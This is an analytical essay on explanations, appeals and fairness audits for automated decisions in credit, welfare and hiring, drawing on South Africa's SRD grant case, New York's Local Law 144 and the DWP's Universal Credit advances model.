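American lenders have had to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal since the 1970s. According to the official commentary on the regulation, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The regulation requires accurate reasons, but the commentary explicitly lets lenders leave out how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender with a scoring system may therefore have to list "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with her credit.

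Computer scientists have tried to automate these notices. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that ranks possible lists of reasons by the average Shapley value of the features on them. Shanklin and colleagues analysed this procedure in November 2026. The lists must all be the same length, because otherwise a list with a single reason would always rank highest. In Nadia's case, a list with only her income averages 0.20, while a list with both income and debts averages 0.175.

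Shanklin and colleagues argue that the text and purposes of the law both require the reasons to be faithful to the model. They then check each choice in the procedure against the form of the notice, the rules about its content and the purposes of disclosure. These support some of the choices but leave others open, so a bank could comply in good faith and still send Nadia a different list of reasons than another bank would.

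Other parts of American law help applicants with what to do next. An applicant refused because of a credit report can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it, so she can act if the notice mentions late payments she never made. This right doesn't help her if the notice mentions the age of her car and the car really is old, because there is no error to dispute.

### South Africa's relief grant

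South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a case where the first question is easy and the institution blocks the answer to the third. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to working-age adults who have almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, and from April 2022 people could apply only online. The facts below come mainly from the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

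Software checked each applicant's bank account and several government databases. If more than R624 arrived in the account in a month, the agency treated it all as income, whatever the money was for, and refused the grant because the applicant's income was too high. The databases included records of tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and still listed people who had stopped earning or studying. Both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable.

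A woman with no income might receive R700 from her sister to buy medicine for their mother. If the agency then refused her application, it could explain why completely and faithfully in one sentence, since there was no complicated model to interpret. She would understand at once what had gone wrong, but she could appeal only online, and the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence she had not given when she applied.

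It is uncertain how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 report suggesting that outdated employment data led the agency to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. That estimate predates the April 2022 rules, and when those took effect, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), attributes the drop to the digital process. But the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so we can't tell from the drop how much the software contributed.

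In January 2025 the High Court ruled against the government. Judge Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and allowed the agency to keep asking applicants how they supported themselves. But the judge held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and declared the provisions for the database and bank checks unconstitutional and invalid. The order let people apply in person. It also deleted the word "not" from the rule on appeals, so that applicants could submit new evidence. The government had already conceded that its appeals were too narrow.

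The government said it used these rules to prevent fraud. But it had budgeted for only 10.5 million people while estimating that more than 18.3 million had insufficient means, as the judge noted. The judge concluded that the government had kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients. The government disputes this inference about its motive. If the inference is correct, even a completely faithful explanation of an individual refusal could not have revealed the motive.

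The government's appeal reached the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers defended the system as the only way to reach 15 million people a month. They argued that applicants learn the reasons for a refusal and can correct the relevant database. Judge Twala had called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own records. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that people need "individualised, intelligible reasons", not just a rejection.

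Jason Brickhill, counsel for the campaigners, told the court that there are a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called "a massive red flag". This failure rate is strong evidence that the appeals were not correcting mistakes. But we can infer little from it about how many refusals were wrong, because a tribunal that rechecks the same records and hears no new evidence would reject nearly everyone whether or not the original refusals were correct.

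Proper appeals would be expensive at this scale. If a tribunal member spent 15 minutes on each of a million appeals, the agency would need about 1,600 people working full time for a month. It may be cheaper to refuse fewer people by mistake, for instance by asking about an unusual deposit before treating it as income.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the appeal court had still not given judgment. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028 while it waits to finalise a permanent policy.

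### Explanations built for an appeal

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer propose making justification and contestation, rather than explanation, the main requirements for important automated decisions. An explanation, as they use the word, concerns only the system itself, whereas a justification refers to an outside standard, such as a law. An appeal needs such a standard because a tribunal has to decide whether the institution was entitled to do what it did.

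Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks explanations against the law. They applied it to CalFresh, California's version of the main American food assistance programme, which must send people a notice with the legal basis for a decision. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the programme's regulations into formal statements, each linked to the provision it came from.
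2. Software extracts the office's stated reason and the facts of the case.
3. A program called a solver checks whether all these statements can be true together.
4. If they can't, the solver finds a smallest set of statements that conflict and identifies the legal provisions involved.

Suppose the income limit for a household is $2,000, and a notice refuses benefits for excess income but lists the household's income as $1,900. The solver would find the conflict and point to the rule on income. A claimant could use that conflict directly in an appeal, whereas she could not use a Shapley value that way.

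Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the system on 50 published appeal decisions and report that it found legal violations in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. They add that a failed check means the explanation is flawed but doesn't prove the decision wrong. A notice could also pass when the decision is wrong, for example if the office had mistakenly recorded an income of $2,100 and the checker used that figure. The language model could also mistranslate a regulation. Every case in the test came from someone who appealed, so the results may not show how common bad notices are.

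The system also depends on somebody interpreting the law first. A checker that used the South African agency's reading of "income" would have approved a refusal based on a R700 gift, and it took a lawsuit to challenge that reading. Still, checking notices against the law before an office sends them seems a good use of the technology, because a caseworker could correct a bad refusal before the claimant had to appeal.

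### Do explanations change what happens to people?

Direct evidence is scarce, because most experiments measure whether people feel a decision was fair. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described imaginary loan decisions to 267 people and found that explanations made them feel better informed, while a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) counts such judgments as part of what makes a system fair. But an explanation that reassures Ruth without getting her paid might make her worse off if it persuades her not to appeal.

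Field experiments on related kinds of information are more encouraging. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman studied more than 400,000 American student borrowers and told some of them that they could see their credit scores. Those borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the American tax authority to send letters to 35,050 people who had failed to claim a tax credit, and found that simpler letters led more of them to claim it. Neither experiment tested an explanation of a refusal, and in both, people could act on the information without having to change an official's mind.

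In American health insurance, whether a refusal stands seems to depend heavily on whether anyone appeals it. A 2018 report by the health department's inspector general covered private insurers in Medicare, the public programme for older people. It found that patients and their doctors appealed only 1% of refusals between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers reversed 75% of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder. But government auditors had found incomplete or incorrect denial letters in 45% of the contracts they audited in 2015, and these letters may have discouraged some people from appealing.

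Even a letter that leads many more people to appeal will achieve little if the tribunal can't help them. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 appeal if the letter gives no explanation and 300 if it explains the decision clearly. The table shows how many get their money.

| | Bare refusal | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal reverses 1% of the refusals it hears | 1 | 3 |
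| Tribunal reverses 60% | 60 | 180 |

Better letters help two more people with the first tribunal and 120 more with the second. An office that could make only one reform would do far better to fix the tribunal, which would help 59 more people even if the letters did not improve.

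## Fairness tests as a legal duty

A tribunal hears one refusal at a time, and a single refusal rarely shows whether an office treats some groups more harshly than others. Finding out requires counting the office's decisions by group. American regulators have used such counts to judge employers since the 1970s, and New York City now requires some employers to publish them.

### The four-fifths rule

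The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. To apply it, an investigator calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which hiring software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. If the software had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, and the agencies would generally have regarded it as evidence of "adverse impact".

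The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule works badly for very small and very large employers. A shop that hires 5 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women fails with a ratio of 0.6, though hiring one more woman would have raised it to 0.8, enough to pass. A company that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with 0.82, though chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The rule can also miss disparities that build up in stages. If applicants go through two screens, each with a ratio of 0.85, both screens pass, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.72.

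Under the disparate impact doctrine, which Congress wrote into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, a low ratio gives applicants grounds to challenge a practice but doesn't by itself make the practice illegal. The employer can argue that the practice is a business necessity, and the applicants can propose a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a parcel company asks applicants to lift 30 kg, and 60% of men and 30% of women can do it. If staff lift 30 kg parcels all day, the company will probably win a legal challenge. If no parcel weighs more than 10 kg, it will probably lose. It may also lose if heavy parcels are rare and a cheap trolley would move them. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.5 in all three cases. A company with a ratio of 1 still breaks the law if it rejects even one applicant because she is a woman.

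### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its tool has a ratio of 0.3, though other discrimination laws still apply.

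Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a company gives a tool 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 30%, the law applies. If the company then moves ten points from references to the interview, the law no longer applies, even though the tool still has 40% of the weight.

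In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked whether 391 employers had posted audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Some were nearly useless. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how much of it came from the company that posted the audit.

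The required statistics can also fail to reveal a disparity in who gets selected. For a tool that scores people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 510 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women do, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 200 people, and they are 130 men and 70 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.54.

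Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and the ratio leaves these people out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if they all belonged to one group. If $n$ people in the group applied, $s$ were successful and $x$ applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

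Suppose an employer advances 100 of 200 men, 80 of 200 women and some of 50 people whose sex it doesn't know. The published ratio of women's to men's selection rates leaves out those 50 people and is 0.8. If all 50 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04, depending on how many of them advanced. In the audits that disclosed how many people were left out, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

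### Symbolic compliance or no enforcement?

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that vague civil rights laws leave organisations to work out what counts as compliance. Organisations set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures, which may not change how managers treat people. Edelman called it symbolic compliance when an organisation adopts such structures without achieving what the law requires. Judges then come to accept the structures as proof that the organisation obeys the law.

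Non-enforcement explains more of what happened in New York than symbolic compliance does. Employers complying symbolically would have displayed an audit, and 373 of the 391 displayed none. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. The city had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), but rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them. Complaining was also hard. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, made test calls to the city's hotline and 75% of them never reached the responsible department.

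Lawyers may also have advised some employers not to publish their audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes Wright and colleagues' suggestion that lawyers may consider breaking the law "less risky" than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. The largest possible fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation, and a lawsuit can cost far more. But 53% of the published audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers evidently don't hide every bad result.

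Edelman's account fits the companies that did publish. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which it had failed anybody. The account may also fit the regulator. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. Edelman would have expected officials to accept an audit as proof of fairness, though the city's reviewers may just have been careless.

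More enforcement would help separate the two explanations. If a lack of inspections is the whole problem, inspections should lead employers to publish audits and fix or drop their worst tools, whereas if Edelman is right, audits will multiply and hiring will stay much the same. New York may soon provide some evidence, because the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would only get employers to publish the numbers.

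### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

The consequences of a bad result depend on other laws, chiefly Title VII, and the federal government is abandoning the part of Title VII that covers disparate impact. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. That would make it much easier for the parcel company to defend a 30 kg test for 10 kg parcels.

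The worry about pressure on employers has some basis, because the easiest way to raise a ratio is often to lower the threshold for one group, which does nothing to improve a bad test. But the opinion would allow liability only when a disparity supports "a strong inference of intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). Like Hedden, the opinion treats a gap as evidence of something else. A model can learn a stand-in for race from its training data without anyone intending it, and a rule limited to intentional discrimination would not cover this.

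Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. The government's agenda projected that a final rule would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that the commission had not yet issued one. The EEOC also proposed to stop collecting the workforce reports whose race and sex categories New York's audits use (EEOC, 2026).

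The opinion leaves Title VII and court precedents unchanged, so applicants can still sue, as AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* explains. State law also still applies. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparities. An employer that stops testing won't have to explain a bad ratio to the EEOC, but may not learn of the disparity until an applicant's lawyer raises it.

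### A department that marks its own work

British public bodies have a general duty to consider equality, but no law like New York's specifies which statistics they must publish. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) devised its own test for the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances. It borrowed its threshold for disparities from the four-fifths rule, calling any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 "notable".

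DWP's July 2025 assessment uses two ratios. One compares how often the model refers each group to staff. The other compares how often staff then refuse each group the advance, which the department counts as a correct referral.

| Group (compared with) | Referred | Referral correct | The department's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
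| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness (no illness reported) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The department regards a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, which is a strange test. If staff refused 40 of every 100 single claimants the model referred, they would refuse only about 10 of every 100 claimants from couples. The other 90 would have been checked unnecessarily, compared with 60 of the single claimants. By the standard of sufficiency, the model refers couples far too readily. The department called this result good because the model also refers couples slightly less often. Yet it found fault with the result for foreigners, whose referrals are correct about as often as British people's.

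The department does deserve credit for comparing referral rates. The model was 49 times as likely to refer people over 65, who made up 0.1% of the data, as people aged 35 to 44. Since no group's referral rate can exceed 100%, the rate for the younger group was at most about 2%. If the department had instead compared the shares of people not referred, the ratio for those aged 55 to 65 would have been at least 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule.

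Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the assessment, because too few of the people referred answered the department's optional equality questions. According to Computer Weekly, the department reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" after an earlier internal analysis that also covered disability and marital status. This time it found "minimal concerns" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

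Its reasons were that staff make every decision without being told that the model referred the case, that fraud is found about three times as often in the cases the model refers as in a control sample, and that the median delay for people whom staff then approve is one day. These reasons are relevant, and New York's audits include nothing like them. But a median delay of one day is compatible with some people waiting much longer, and it leaves out people whom staff wrongly refused, who are counted as successes in the statistics.

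The model has also saved only a modest amount. The department's top official told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected, Civil Service World reports. The department had four more models in development and testing by 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The 2025 assessment covers only advances, so its findings don't apply to the model that the department is now testing to select existing claims for review.

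### Can software apply discrimination law?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2021 that fairness under EU law cannot be automated. The EU's Court of Justice has never fixed how large a disparity must be to count as discrimination, or which groups to compare. National judges decide these points case by case, so engineers have no formula to copy. Wachter and her colleagues still wanted judges to have better statistics, and proposed one that compares groups after dividing people by a relevant factor.

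Suppose a company's engineering department accepts half of its applicants and its design department accepts a tenth. Of 100 men, 80 apply to engineering and 20 to design, so 42 get in. Of 100 women, 20 apply to engineering and 80 to design, so 18 get in. The impact ratio is 0.43 overall but 1 within each department. The ratio within departments seems fairer if applicants chose freely, but it hides discrimination if recruiters steered women towards design. Software can calculate both ratios, but a judge needs evidence about the recruiters to know which one to use.

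Sargeant and Magnusson are more optimistic in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2025). They translate British law, which is still broadly similar to the EU's, into the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. They agree that ordinary parity metrics don't capture the legal test. A lender that rejects people for using Android phones may penalise the poor, but poverty isn't a protected characteristic. Conversely, a model that isn't given applicants' sex can still discriminate directly if it uses an exact stand-in such as pregnancy.

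Their own criterion, "conditional estimation parity", requires roughly that, among people who are alike in legitimate respects, a model's probability estimates be no further from the truth for one group than for another. This is closer to the law than comparing outcomes alone. But nobody can observe a person's true probability, and someone still has to decide which respects are legitimate. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. An engineer has to choose a model before any court reviews it, and a formal account of the law can help her avoid obvious violations, but she can't use it to determine in advance how a court will judge the model.

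The EU's AI Act also prescribes no fairness metric or threshold. It will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and try to correct them, and public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. For listed uses such as hiring and welfare, these duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027, along with the right to an explanation. Ordinary equality law applies in the meantime, but it may have gaps. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, complain that a draft reform of Germany's equal-treatment act ignores algorithmic discrimination.

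### In defence of a crude number

Whatever their limits, these statistics let outsiders check things that institutions might not otherwise disclose. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the DWP went to court to try to keep details of the advances model's data risks secret. The IMA, a watchdog, received assurances about nationality based on classified material that nobody else can check. But anyone can read the published ratio for couples and dispute the department's verdict on it. Similarly, because the companies' audits were available to reread, the comptroller could find 17 problems that New York City had missed.

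A published number is much more useful with the counts used to calculate it. Gerchick and colleagues were able to put bounds on New York's ratios because many audits gave the number of applicants. The DWP's tables give only ratios, so outsiders can't work out the false positive rates. The department could probably estimate them, since it also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk. With enough of these cases in each group, it could publish the figures needed to check separation as well as sufficiency.

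Publication also has to be hard to avoid. Some employers in New York erased old audit results by posting new audits at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, run by the regulator, that preserves every earlier audit. An archive wouldn't reach employers who publish nothing because they say the law doesn't cover them. A city could require every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and how much weight it gives them, so that staying silent would no longer be safer than publishing a bad ratio.
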